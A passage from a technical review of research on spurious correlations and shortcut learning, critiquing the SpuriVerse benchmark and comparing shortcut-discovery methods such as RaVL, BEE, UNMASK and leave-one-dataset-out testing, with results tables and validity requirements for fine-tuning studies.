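| Llama 3.2, 90B | 31.5 | 31.5 | 36.7 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 33.9 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37.9 | 33.1 | 45.0 | 80.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 21.0 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 15.3 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 27.1 | 43.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 29.8 | 28.1 | 35.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
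| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.4 | 21.8 | 40.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |

The June abstract gives the best score as 37.1%, although two models score 37.9% in the same version's table. The abstract's figure is for closed models, of which Qwen-VL-Max was the best. In Yang and colleagues' final version, the best score is 35.0%, from the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, but it is still attributed to Llama 11B and the larger Qwen2.5-VL in the text, and to Qwen-VL-Max in the introduction.

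Between the two versions, Llama 11B's score on the same 124 photographs fell by 12.6 points and LLaVA 1.6's rose by 14.4. The final version reports spreads of 3 points or less for all anchor scores, so something in the set-up probably changed, and the ranking of the models is not very reliable. Every model still does far worse on the anchors than on ordinary questions in both versions, and the gap is at least 39 points in the final one.

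### How much of the low scores comes from the selection

GPT-4o's score on the anchors is partly a result of how they were selected. Yang and colleagues chose only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so it would score zero if it repeated its original answers. It has the lowest anchor score in the final table but the third highest on the spurious pictures.

Selecting questions that GPT-4o got wrong probably lowers the other models' scores too. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and a question that GPT-4o gets wrong is more likely than average to be ambiguous or to have a wrong official answer. This can push scores below chance even without a spurious feature. GPT-4o gets 82% of random ordinary questions right, so they are a poor comparison. It would be fairer to compare with other questions that GPT-4o got wrong for reasons unrelated to a spurious feature.

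Scores on the core pictures, which lack the spurious features, would be better still. Yang and colleagues conclude that those features cause the difficulty, but they don't report these scores for the 15 models. Scores for the 12 models that took no part in the selection would be especially useful, because the 30-point rule inflates the gap for the other three.

The rule is also lenient. Yang and colleagues don't give its false-positive rate, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a feature has no effect on a model, which gets each picture right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that it gets at least three more of the ten core pictures right than of the ten spurious ones is then about 13%. If the three models' results are also independent, the chance that at least one of them shows such a gap is

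1 − (1 − 0.126)³ ≈ 0.33

so about 65 of the 194 questions would pass even if none of the features mattered. Since 124 passed, many of the effects must be real. On these assumptions, chance accounts for at most about 35 of the 124. The rate for three models would fall to about 9% if their accuracy were 0.9, and it would also be lower if they tended to fail on the same pictures.

The people who refined the features and descriptions could also look at the models' answers on one picture from each group while they worked. They were supposed to make new pictures only when the old ones didn't match the description, but seeing the answers could still have influenced them.

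The generator draws a new scene each time, so the picture with the umbrella differs from the one without it in many other ways and isn't strictly a counterfactual edit. Averaging over ten pictures reduces the effect of these differences but doesn't remove systematic ones, such as clutter. Adding a neutral object, such as a handbag, would show how much of the drop comes from having one more object in the picture.

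### Warning the model

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to think step by step. In the other, they warned it that the picture might contain spurious features, and asked it to describe them and then answer without using them.

| Model | Anchors, plain prompt | Anchors, step by step | Anchors, warning | Ordinary, plain prompt | Ordinary, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
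| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 70.2% | 72.2% |

The warning raised accuracy on the anchors by 14 to 26 points and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points. They still conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution, because even 51.6% is only 10.9 points above chance, but chance is the wrong baseline for questions chosen because a strong model failed them. They also call the improvement from step-by-step reasoning insignificant, although it was 5 to 9 points on the spurious pictures for all three models.

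### Fine-tuning on misleading pictures

They then fine-tuned two of the models with LoRA, using 70% of the 124 correlations for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five different splits. The test questions therefore involve correlations absent from the training data. The mixed set combines the spurious pictures with a similar number of ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Anchors, Llama | Anchors, Qwen | Spurious, Llama | Spurious, Qwen | Ordinary, Llama | Ordinary, Qwen |
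|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 39.2% | 41.9% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Anchors | 59.2% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 45.1% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Spurious pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Mixed | 71.2% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

After fine-tuning on the spurious pictures, Qwen's accuracy on unseen anchors rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Each split has only about 25 test anchors, but a 43-point gain is much too large to be noise. Yang and colleagues infer that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they had relied on shortcuts to answer them.

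The fine-tuning may instead have taught a new shortcut. In every one of these training pictures, a conspicuous feature suggests a wrong answer, which is itself a perfect spurious correlation. A model can lower its loss by using more of the information in the scene, but also by learning to avoid the obvious answer.

The second rule would be enough to answer most questions correctly. If every question has either two or four options, a chance level of 40.7% means about 63% of them have two. A model that identified the tempting answer and chose at random among the others would get all the two-option questions right and a third of the rest, or about 75% overall. Qwen scored 78.4% and Llama scored 80.0%.

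But neither model can have applied this rule to every question. Qwen's original answer is right on 81.2% of ordinary questions, so a model that always rejected that answer would get at most 18.8% right, whereas the fine-tuned model gets 67.2%. If it learned to reject the obvious answer, it does so selectively, perhaps when the picture contains something eye-catching. That would be a cruder skill than the one Yang and colleagues have in mind, but it would still have some use.

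### The trouble with option B

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that more than 60% of SpuriVerse's correct answers are option B, which gives models an even simpler shortcut. A model that always chose B would beat chance and every model in the table of 15. Yang and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options, so a model fine-tuned on some of the questions could do better on the rest just by learning to favour B.

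When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 641 questions from other datasets, its score on SpuriVerse rose from 39.6% to 50.2%. When they shuffled the answer options, it rose only from 39.8% to 40.2%, so nearly all of the improvement had come from the position of the answers. Always choosing B could account for a good part of Qwen's 78.4%, though not all of it.

The skew may come from yes-or-no questions. A misleading feature often suggests that something is present or happening when it isn't, so the right answer is "no", which is usually the second option. If so, shuffling the options isn't enough, because a model could still learn to answer "no". The training data would also need equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

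### What the mixed data show, and what would decide

Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the accuracy Qwen had lost on such questions, but lowered its accuracy on the anchors by 13.6 points. If the model had learned to look at the whole scene, the ordinary questions shouldn't have interfered so much, since looking carefully helps with both kinds of question. They would interfere more with a rule such as "distrust the obvious answer" or "choose B", because they contradict it.

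This is some evidence for the new shortcut, but it is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' explanation. If shortcuts help with ordinary questions, training on those questions will teach the model to use the shortcuts again. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the share of spurious pictures in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on the anchors rose as accuracy on ordinary questions fell, which both explanations also predict.

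The claim that models need shortcuts for their ordinary accuracy is harder to defend. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the anchors, it gained 10.4 points and did no worse on ordinary questions. That gain is uncertain, since it amounts to only 13 more correct answers out of 125 across the five splits. Llama also lost accuracy in the same experiment. The warning in the prompt is better evidence against the claim, because it helped all three models with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

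Testing the model on pictures in which the spurious feature points to the correct answer would distinguish between the explanations. If a person holds an umbrella in the rain, a model that examines the scene should answer "rainy", while a model that has learned to reject the obvious answer should answer "sunny". One could also fine-tune on equal numbers of pictures in which the feature is helpful and misleading, with the options shuffled and the answers balanced, so that neither following nor rejecting the feature would improve accuracy. If Qwen still reached 78% on the anchors and stayed at 81% on ordinary questions, that would be strong evidence for a general skill.

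Asking the questions without the pictures would also help. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* covers a Stanford study in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their scores on image benchmarks when the images were missing. If the fine-tuned Qwen did well on SpuriVerse without the pictures, it must have learned something about the questions or the answers instead.

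### Later use and related benchmarks

Ye and colleagues used SpuriVerse to test VISTA, in which a language model that can't see the picture puts questions to a vision model that can. The vision model answers only simple questions, such as whether a mug is red, and refuses any that require inference. They trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the same 641 questions. With the options shuffled, Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.5% by itself, 47.4% when prompted to reason step by step, and 53.8% as part of VISTA. Its accuracy on a set of everyday questions hardly changed (75.3% by itself and 76.4% in VISTA). This is further evidence that a model can rely less on misleading features without losing ordinary accuracy.

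The SpuriVerse paper also reports that ordinary fine-tuning makes these models rely more on visual shortcuts. Fine-tuning Qwen on the 641 questions lowered its SpuriVerse score from 37.5% to 34.8%, but Llama's score barely changed. A drop of 2.7 points in one of two models is weak support for the claim, especially without a clean copy for comparison.

There don't seem to be any published SpuriVerse scores for models released in 2026, so we don't know how current models do on it. Newer, larger models aren't necessarily more robust. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models and finds that the size and curation of the training data predict robustness to spurious correlations more reliably than model scale. However, the 194 include models like CLIP, which don't answer questions.

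MM-SpuBench, the vision-language benchmark that Yang and colleagues consider closest to SpuriVerse, asks a model which of four features, three spurious and one core, is best for identifying an object. They object that a model might choose a spurious feature when asked but still use the core feature to recognise the object. SpuriVerse avoids this problem by testing a model's answers to questions about the scene. *MVI-Bench* (2025) pairs each misleading image with a normal one, which allows the comparison missing from the SpuriVerse results, but only a very small fraction of its cases involve spurious correlations.

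In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues use a language model and an object detector to find misleading cues, then measure how these affect whether a model recognises an object. *Seeing What's Not There* (2025), which uses the same method, reports that removing the cues lowers accuracy, and that their presence can make models more than ten times as likely to report an absent object. Moss, for example, is a cue for the ruffed grouse, a woodland bird.

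None of the prompts that Hosseini and colleagues tried was effective, whereas the warning in Yang and colleagues' experiment helped a good deal. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference, because a model that has been warned can switch from the obvious answer to another option, which on SpuriVerse is often correct.

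## Finding shortcuts that nobody planted in the training data

People who fine-tune a model on ordinary data usually don't know which spurious features the data contain, so they can't use worst-group accuracy or counterfactual edits. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples doesn't help much either, because those examples come from the same source as the training data and mostly follow the same correlations.

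The held-back examples may not include a single counterexample. ImageNet, for instance, has about 50 validation images per class. If one in a hundred pictures of some class goes against a correlation, the chance that all 50 follow it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a class contains no counterexamples to a shortcut, a model that relies completely on the shortcut loses no accuracy on that class. SpuriVerse searches for shortcuts through a model's errors, so it can't find one that has caused no errors. Each method below therefore needs a source of counterexamples or some way to do without them.

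### Comparing image regions

In *RaVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) search a set of labelled images for counterexamples, using a method for models like CLIP that match pictures with text. Their example is a model fine-tuned on captioned animal pictures in which butterflies usually appear with flowers. The evaluation images need class labels, but not labels for the flowers.

They cut each image into regions and use the model to convert every region into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar regions. A clustering algorithm then groups the regions, so flowers might form one cluster and wings another.

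They then look for clusters that contribute to errors. For each cluster, they take the classes where accuracy is lower when the cluster is present, and collect the misclassified images that contain it. In each image, they find the region that most resembles the class the model wrongly predicted. If the model mistakes a beetle for a butterfly and the most butterfly-like region is a flower, they attribute the error to the flower cluster. They keep a cluster only if it accounts for at least a quarter of these errors in at least one class.

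They rank the remaining clusters by how much accuracy differs between images with and without the cluster:

G = Σ w_y · |p_in − p_out|, summed over the classes y

w_y = 2 · min(n_in, n_out) / (n_in + n_out)

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of images of class y with and without the cluster, and p_in and p_out are the model's accuracies on them. Suppose 80 butterfly images contain flowers and 20 don't, and the model gets 95% of the first group and 45% of the second right. The weight w_y is 0.4, and butterflies add 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 to G. If all 100 images contained flowers, the weight would be zero, so butterflies would add nothing and the method would depend on finding flowers in pictures of other animals.

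To test the method, Varma and colleagues needed models with known shortcuts. They made 520 fine-tuning sets by selecting photographs in which an object was correlated with a word, and 100 more by adding a red rectangle to pictures of digits or clothes. They fine-tuned a model on each set three times and kept only the runs in which it had clearly learned the intended shortcut. For one version of CLIP, they kept 129 of the 300 runs with the rectangle and 171 of the 1,560 runs with photographs, so the rectangle became a strong shortcut about four times as often as the natural objects did. The correlations may also have differed in strength, but the result fits the suspicion that planted features exaggerate how readily fine-tuning creates shortcuts.

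Across 654 such cases from several pretrained models, 61.8% of the ten most typical regions in the top-ranked cluster contained the intended feature, compared with 21.2% for regions in random order. The figure rose to 91.1% for the strongest shortcuts. These results are probably optimistic, because Varma and colleagues supplied the correct outlines of the regions, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

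They also applied the method to 12 publicly available models. One version of CLIP was 48.2 points more accurate on pictures of fast food restaurants when a shop sign was visible. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, was 15.3 points more accurate on X-rays of enlarged hearts when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. The CLIP model was only pretrained, so its dependence on signs can't have come from fine-tuning on scenes, and a sign is reasonable evidence of a restaurant. The metal clips are a better example of a spurious feature, but the result doesn't show whether PubMedCLIP learned to use them from the medical images.

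### Searching a classifier's weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, try to find shortcuts without counterexamples. Their method, BEE, searches the weights of a linear classifier trained on top of a frozen model. BEE finds words, whereas GRASP, which also searches weights, finds a direction that someone has to interpret.

This is possible because CLIP places pictures and text in the same embedding space. The classifier has one weight vector for each class, and Păduraru and colleagues set it at first to the embedding of the class's name. For "fire truck", the starting weights are

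w_k⁰ = M("fire truck")

where M is CLIP's text encoder. They then train the classifier on the labelled images, which moves each vector towards whatever helps to predict its class. If firemen appear in many pictures of fire trucks, the vector may move towards "firemen".

To get a list of candidate concepts, they have a captioning model describe the training images and extract key phrases from the descriptions. A language model and a dictionary database remove phrases that refer to the classes themselves. They then score each remaining concept c for each class k:

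s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min over all classes k′ of w_k′ · M(c)

A concept scores highly if it is close to the class's trained weights and far from those of at least one other class. An automatic cut-off keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

Păduraru and colleagues describe this as tracking how fine-tuning moves the weights, but the score uses only the final weights. Suppose "firemen" scores 0.25 for the fire truck class after fine-tuning. CLIP learned from captions that probably often mentioned firemen and fire trucks together, so the score could already have been 0.20 before fine-tuning, which would then have added only 0.05. Subtracting the initial score would be easy, since the initial weights are known.

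To test the ImageNet concepts, they used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make 1,000 pictures for each prompt and checked by hand that the pictures matched the description.

| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct without it | Correct with it | Suggested wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
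| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

These concepts cut accuracy by up to 95% on generated pictures of one class, but accuracy on ImageNet's own images doesn't change. The abstract describes this as a drop in ImageNet accuracy.

### How much the generated pictures prove

The peafowl result is good evidence that firemen make this classifier more likely to answer "fire truck". Adding people probably makes the bird smaller and the scene busier, which could lower accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why 93.4% of the answers were the one class BEE had predicted. The other two cases are weaker evidence. Shrimp look somewhat like lobsters, so the classifier may have confused the two without relying on any correlation between them. The hairless dogs were hard to recognise even without the newspaper.

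The size of the effect is less certain. Păduraru and colleagues repeated the peafowl test with 40 pictures from ChatGPT-4o, half of them with a firefighter. Accuracy was 100% without the firefighter and 50% with one, and every error was again "fire truck". Twenty pictures is a small sample, but 50% is still far above 5.3%, so the effect depends heavily on how the pictures are composed. The researchers report the same pattern in news photographs but don't say how many they used.

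An image generator may also have learned the correlation being tested. If its training images mostly show firemen next to fire engines, it may add hoses, flashing lights or a fire station to the scene. The pictures would pass a check for fire engines and still contain several other cues. Using the same birds with people in other uniforms would help isolate the effect of the firemen.

Generated pictures can't show how often a shortcut matters in practice, because they can combine things that rarely appear together, such as peafowl and firemen. A more likely error would be for the model to label a picture of firefighters at a house as a fire truck, and how often such pictures come up depends on who uses the model and for what.

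### Medical notes and data without counterexamples

With text, one can add a phrase to an example without changing the rest. Păduraru and colleagues trained a classifier on the notes from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, to predict whether the label was "no finding". BEE picked out the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph". Notes about healthy patients often mention that the examination showed nothing, while notes about sick patients tend to name the disease.

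When they added "chest examination" to every note, the classifier recognised 2.1% more of the "no finding" cases and 2.2% fewer of the others. The effect is small, and adding a different phrase for comparison would show how much of it is due to these particular words. They also wrote a sentence stating that both the chest examination and the radiograph had found disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". One sentence written to cause an error doesn't show how common such errors are.

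To test BEE on data without counterexamples, they removed the minority groups from three standard benchmarks, so that no waterbird in the Waterbirds training set appeared on land. Using the concepts that BEE found, they then added a penalty to the training loss. For a concept b, the penalty is proportional to

Σ (w_k · M(b) − average of w_j · M(b) over all classes j)², summed over the classes k

which is zero when all the classes are equally similar to the concept. If b is "lake", the penalty discourages the classifier from placing "waterbird" closer to it than "landbird". The table gives worst-group accuracy. Lg is an earlier method in which a language model proposes suspicious concepts from image captions.

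| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on random unrelated concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on Lg's concepts | 50.4% | 8.3% | – |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

Group DRO doesn't help, as expected without counterexamples. BEE's concepts help on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and the row with random concepts shows that most of this gain comes from choosing the right concepts. On CelebA, the improvement is within the variation between runs. All the scores are still low, so knowing the name of a shortcut only partly makes up for the missing counterexamples.

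BEE can only find concepts that the captions mention. A captioning model trained on everyday photographs might well overlook a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. The filter can also mislabel relevant concepts as spurious. For offensive comments, BEE's list of spurious concepts includes "hate" and "troll", which seem relevant to whether a comment is offensive.

### Writing rules and editing them out

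Ravuru and Srivastava create their own counterexamples by editing text. Their method, UNMASK, first shows GPT-4o small batches of training examples without the labels. GPT-4o proposes patterns that shouldn't matter to the task, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. Because the rules are code, running them on every training example takes little compute and always gives the same answer for the same example.

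A second language model checks the code against the description, and the pipeline then merges duplicates. A statistical test determines whether examples that satisfy each remaining rule have one label unusually often, and repeating the test on separate data removes chance findings. For MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, these steps reduced 625 proposed rules to 10.

The last two steps examine the fine-tuned model. The first checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For rules that pass, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another model checks the result. The average change in the model's probability is

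Δp = average of [p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)]

A rule counts as verified if the probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. Rewriting also avoids the problem with deleting words like "never", because a rewrite can keep the contradiction and express it without a negation.

Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine of the ten rules in BERT and six in RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

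| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Verified | Verified |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Verified | Verified |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Verified | Verified |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Verified | Not verified |
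| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not verified | Not verified |

They conclude from the last rule that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this rule is poor evidence for it. Its effect is about as large as the one for negation words, and it failed the test mainly because only 27 different examples were available. They calculate that a test with that many examples would detect an effect this large only about a third of the time.

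Faulty edits could also account for part of the smaller effects among the verified rules. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited sentence pairs clearly kept their original label. The other five were borderline, such as when "never" became "rarely". In the worst case, if 10% of the edits removed the contradiction and the model's probability correctly fell by 80 points on each, the average would fall by eight points, the same as the measured effect for negation words.

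The method found no shortcuts in the sentiment experiments, which is somewhat reassuring. Words like "superb" and "terrible" passed the statistical test on two sets of film reviews. But when the rewrites removed these words and kept the opinion, BERT's predictions changed by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 rules with enough examples was verified. So editing a text doesn't automatically produce an effect. The result also suggests that BERT could get the sentiment from the rest of the review, although this was a single model trained once on each dataset.

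### Rules for comments and preferences

On CivilComments, the method produced ten rules. Six contain words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and together they cover six of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled, all except male and female. Three others concern insults such as "idiot", interjections, and frequent use of "you". Ravuru and Srivastava verified all ten rules in both models, where the probability of "toxic" fell by 24 to 67 points.

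These figures exaggerate the effect of individual rules, because the edits removed all the patterns in a comment at once. If a comment contains both "Muslim" and "idiot", the whole change counts toward each rule. The largest effect was for insults, which are arguably a core feature of toxic comments. Neither the statistics nor the edits can settle whether insults are a shortcut, because that depends on what the moderators want the classifier to do.

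The rules were still useful as group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to balance the data and retrain BERT's last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. They also tried a simpler alternative, using the ten words most strongly associated with a label. These words were all insults and included none of the identities. Retraining with them gave 64.8%, with large differences between runs. But the words did better than the rules with another debiasing method (69.3% against 66.0%), so the rules' advantage depends on the method.

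They also applied the discovery steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer. In another part, length and formatting were mostly associated with rejected answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules was significant. They didn't test a reward model, so these are only correlations in the data. Many refusals are the right answer to a harmful request, so the safety result may mostly reflect the task.

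A rule can only describe something that a line of code can check. UNMASK would therefore miss a shortcut based on tone or subject matter, such as the political slant of a forum's financial advice, unless particular words revealed it.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Another approach is to test the model on data from a source it hasn't seen, as Zech and colleagues did when they tested their pneumonia detector in Indiana. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train on all but one of several datasets, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. They don't have to guess which feature is spurious, because any feature specific to the training sources is likely to be absent or misleading in the new one.

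In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. He trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of frozen language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the label right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

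With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the sources in training and testing, gave an AUC of 0.996, while holding out whole datasets for testing gave 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Five datasets with both kinds of prompt had an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points, so the gap wasn't limited to datasets with a single label.

A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy. As with the network that recognised hospitals, this result shows that information about the source was available, but not that the malicious-prompt detector used it.

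To look for such use, Fomin broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as many features of which only a few are active at once. He then compared each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

r_j = the smallest value of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j over all datasets i

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out, r is 0.15. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if r was below 0.5. In Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) met that threshold, and in another model, Gemma, the share was 44%. Other reasonable thresholds gave shares from 14% to 56% for Llama.

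This measure can mistake useful features for shortcuts. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is missing, even if it detects the attack correctly. Taking the smallest of many ratios also makes a low value more likely by chance. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the AUC barely changed, and he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Other features may have taken their place, or the gap may arise because the held-out datasets contain unfamiliar attacks. A drop on new data doesn't show whether the model learned a shortcut or lacked relevant examples.

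### Reversing a correlation in misinformation data

Researchers can also rearrange a single dataset so that a suspected correlation reverses between training and testing. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, did this with 16 misinformation datasets and seven detectors. They used classifiers to label each text's sentiment, style, topic and predictability. In the training set, for example, false stories might be mostly negative and true ones mostly positive, while the test set had the reverse. They compared the results with those from training on a random sample of the same size.

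The effects varied greatly. For a detector built on DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, reversing sentiment on a set of Twitter rumours lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0%. Reversing style lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 14.1% on a set of altered quiz answers, but the same change raised it from 50% to 100% on a set of COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Some of this variation may be noise, because many of the test sets seem to be tiny. The Twitter rumour figures, for example, would fit 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29.

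Wan and colleagues set the correlations by selecting examples, though they describe these shortcuts as naturally present in the datasets. The words and opinions are natural, but in the Twitter rumours, true and false stories had similar sentiment before the selection. The experiment therefore shows what a detector learns from a skewed sample, but gives little evidence of whether it would learn the same thing from the original data.

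Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 rewrite the texts to add a sentiment directly. After training on these texts, the detector was up to 26.7% more accurate at classifying sentiment on two unrelated datasets, although it had been trained only to detect misinformation. Testing for a suspected shortcut in this way is useful because it needs no counterexamples from the original task. Language models that they prompted without fine-tuning were much less affected by the rewriting, but these were poor detectors to begin with, at 54% to 59% accuracy.

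### Whether the methods trace a shortcut to fine-tuning

Finding a shortcut in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that fine-tuning created it, and the methods differ in how much of the three-way comparison they provide.

| Method | Source of counterexamples | Does it name the feature? | Does it trace the shortcut to the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaVL | Labelled evaluation images | As a group of similar image regions | No |
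| BEE | None for the search, generated pictures for the test | In words | Only indirectly, through other models trained on the same data |
| UNMASK | Edited texts | As a rule in code | Only indirectly |
| Leaving out datasets | Another dataset | No, unless one also examines the weights | Partly, by retraining without one source |
| Reversed misinformation data | Selected test examples | Someone chooses it beforehand | Yes, for the correlation that the researchers created |

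Wan and colleagues come closest to the full comparison, because their random training set roughly stands in for a clean copy of the data. But they had to choose the features first, so their experiment can only test shortcuts they already suspected. Fomin's retraining also changes the data and leaves the pretrained model fixed. If a feature's weight drops sharply when a certain dataset is left out, the classifier's reliance on the feature must have depended on that dataset. However, leaving out a dataset removes its useful examples along with its quirks.

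UNMASK has no clean copy, but it does compare two models. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same sentence pairs, yet three of the rules were verified only in BERT. Small samples may explain some of that difference, but for the rule about "no" and "none", RoBERTa showed practically no effect on the same 78 examples. The correlation in the fine-tuning data was therefore not enough to create the dependency in every model, and the pretrained model also mattered. A clean copy would be fairly easy to make by using the rules to balance the training data before fine-tuning.

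Păduraru and colleagues argue that the shortcuts BEE found come mostly from ImageNet, because networks trained on it independently of CLIP make the same mistakes. Adding firemen to pictures of peafowl lowered accuracy in all ten of the networks they highlight, by between 18.5 and 95.4 points. This is fairly good evidence that ImageNet can teach the association. But CLIP's accuracy fell by 94.7 points, more than in nine of those ten networks, so CLIP may have learned a similar association in pretraining. They acknowledge that separating the two sources is still an open problem. For this example, a simple first step would be to classify the same pictures using CLIP's initial weights, which are the embeddings of the class names. If that classifier already labeled the peafowl pictures as fire trucks, at least part of the dependency came from pretraining.

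## What a realistic study of fine-tuning would need

Methods such as BEE and UNMASK can find shortcuts in ordinary data, but they can't reliably show where a shortcut came from. The experiments that can show this mostly use shortcuts researchers chose themselves. A realistic study, meaning one whose results should hold for the fine-tuning people actually do, would have to find shortcuts in ordinary data and show where they came from.

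### What the result should apply to

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a way to state those assumptions. They define the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ as

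τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where the recipe covers the model, the data and the settings, y is the outcome, and ∅ means leaving the recipe as it is. In our case ψ is a recipe that people really use, y is the model's reliance R on a spurious feature, and the change is to remove the correlation from the data. So −τ is the R_skewed − R_clean of the three-way comparison.

A study can get this quantity wrong in four ways. The estimate may be too noisy (a problem of statistical validity), or the difference may have some other cause (internal validity). The result may not hold for the recipe we care about (external validity), or the study may measure something other than what we want to know (construct validity).

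External validity accounts for four of the requirements:

- **Data that people collected for a real purpose.** Merged sources, form letters and one annotator's habits create different correlations from those in text that crowdworkers write to order.
- **A correlation at its natural strength.** The gender shortcut that Matton and colleagues studied did much less damage near its natural strength than in their main experiments.
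- **A current model and the usual training recipe.** König and colleagues give a warning from privacy research, where people often fine-tune a model on private text for several passes as a cheap substitute for pretraining on it once. This overestimates how much the model would leak. Someone who trains for 30 passes to study what companies do in three could make a similar mistake.
- **Several tasks.** Bell and colleagues found that benchmarks disagree about which remedy is best, so a result from one dataset may not hold for the next.

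The study must meet two more requirements to have construct validity. Researchers studying how often ordinary data create shortcuts shouldn't choose the feature in advance, because they will tend to pick one that looks likely to become a shortcut. They should also test the model outside the training topic. In the Reddit experiment, for example, the political slant mattered most when the model wrote about something other than money. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is testing on data from another source.

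For internal validity, a study needs a pretrained baseline, a control fine-tuned on data without the correlation, and a causal check such as a counterfactual edit, because a drop in accuracy can have many causes. It also needs enough counterexamples and training runs for its results to be statistically valid.

### What natural shifts can and can't show

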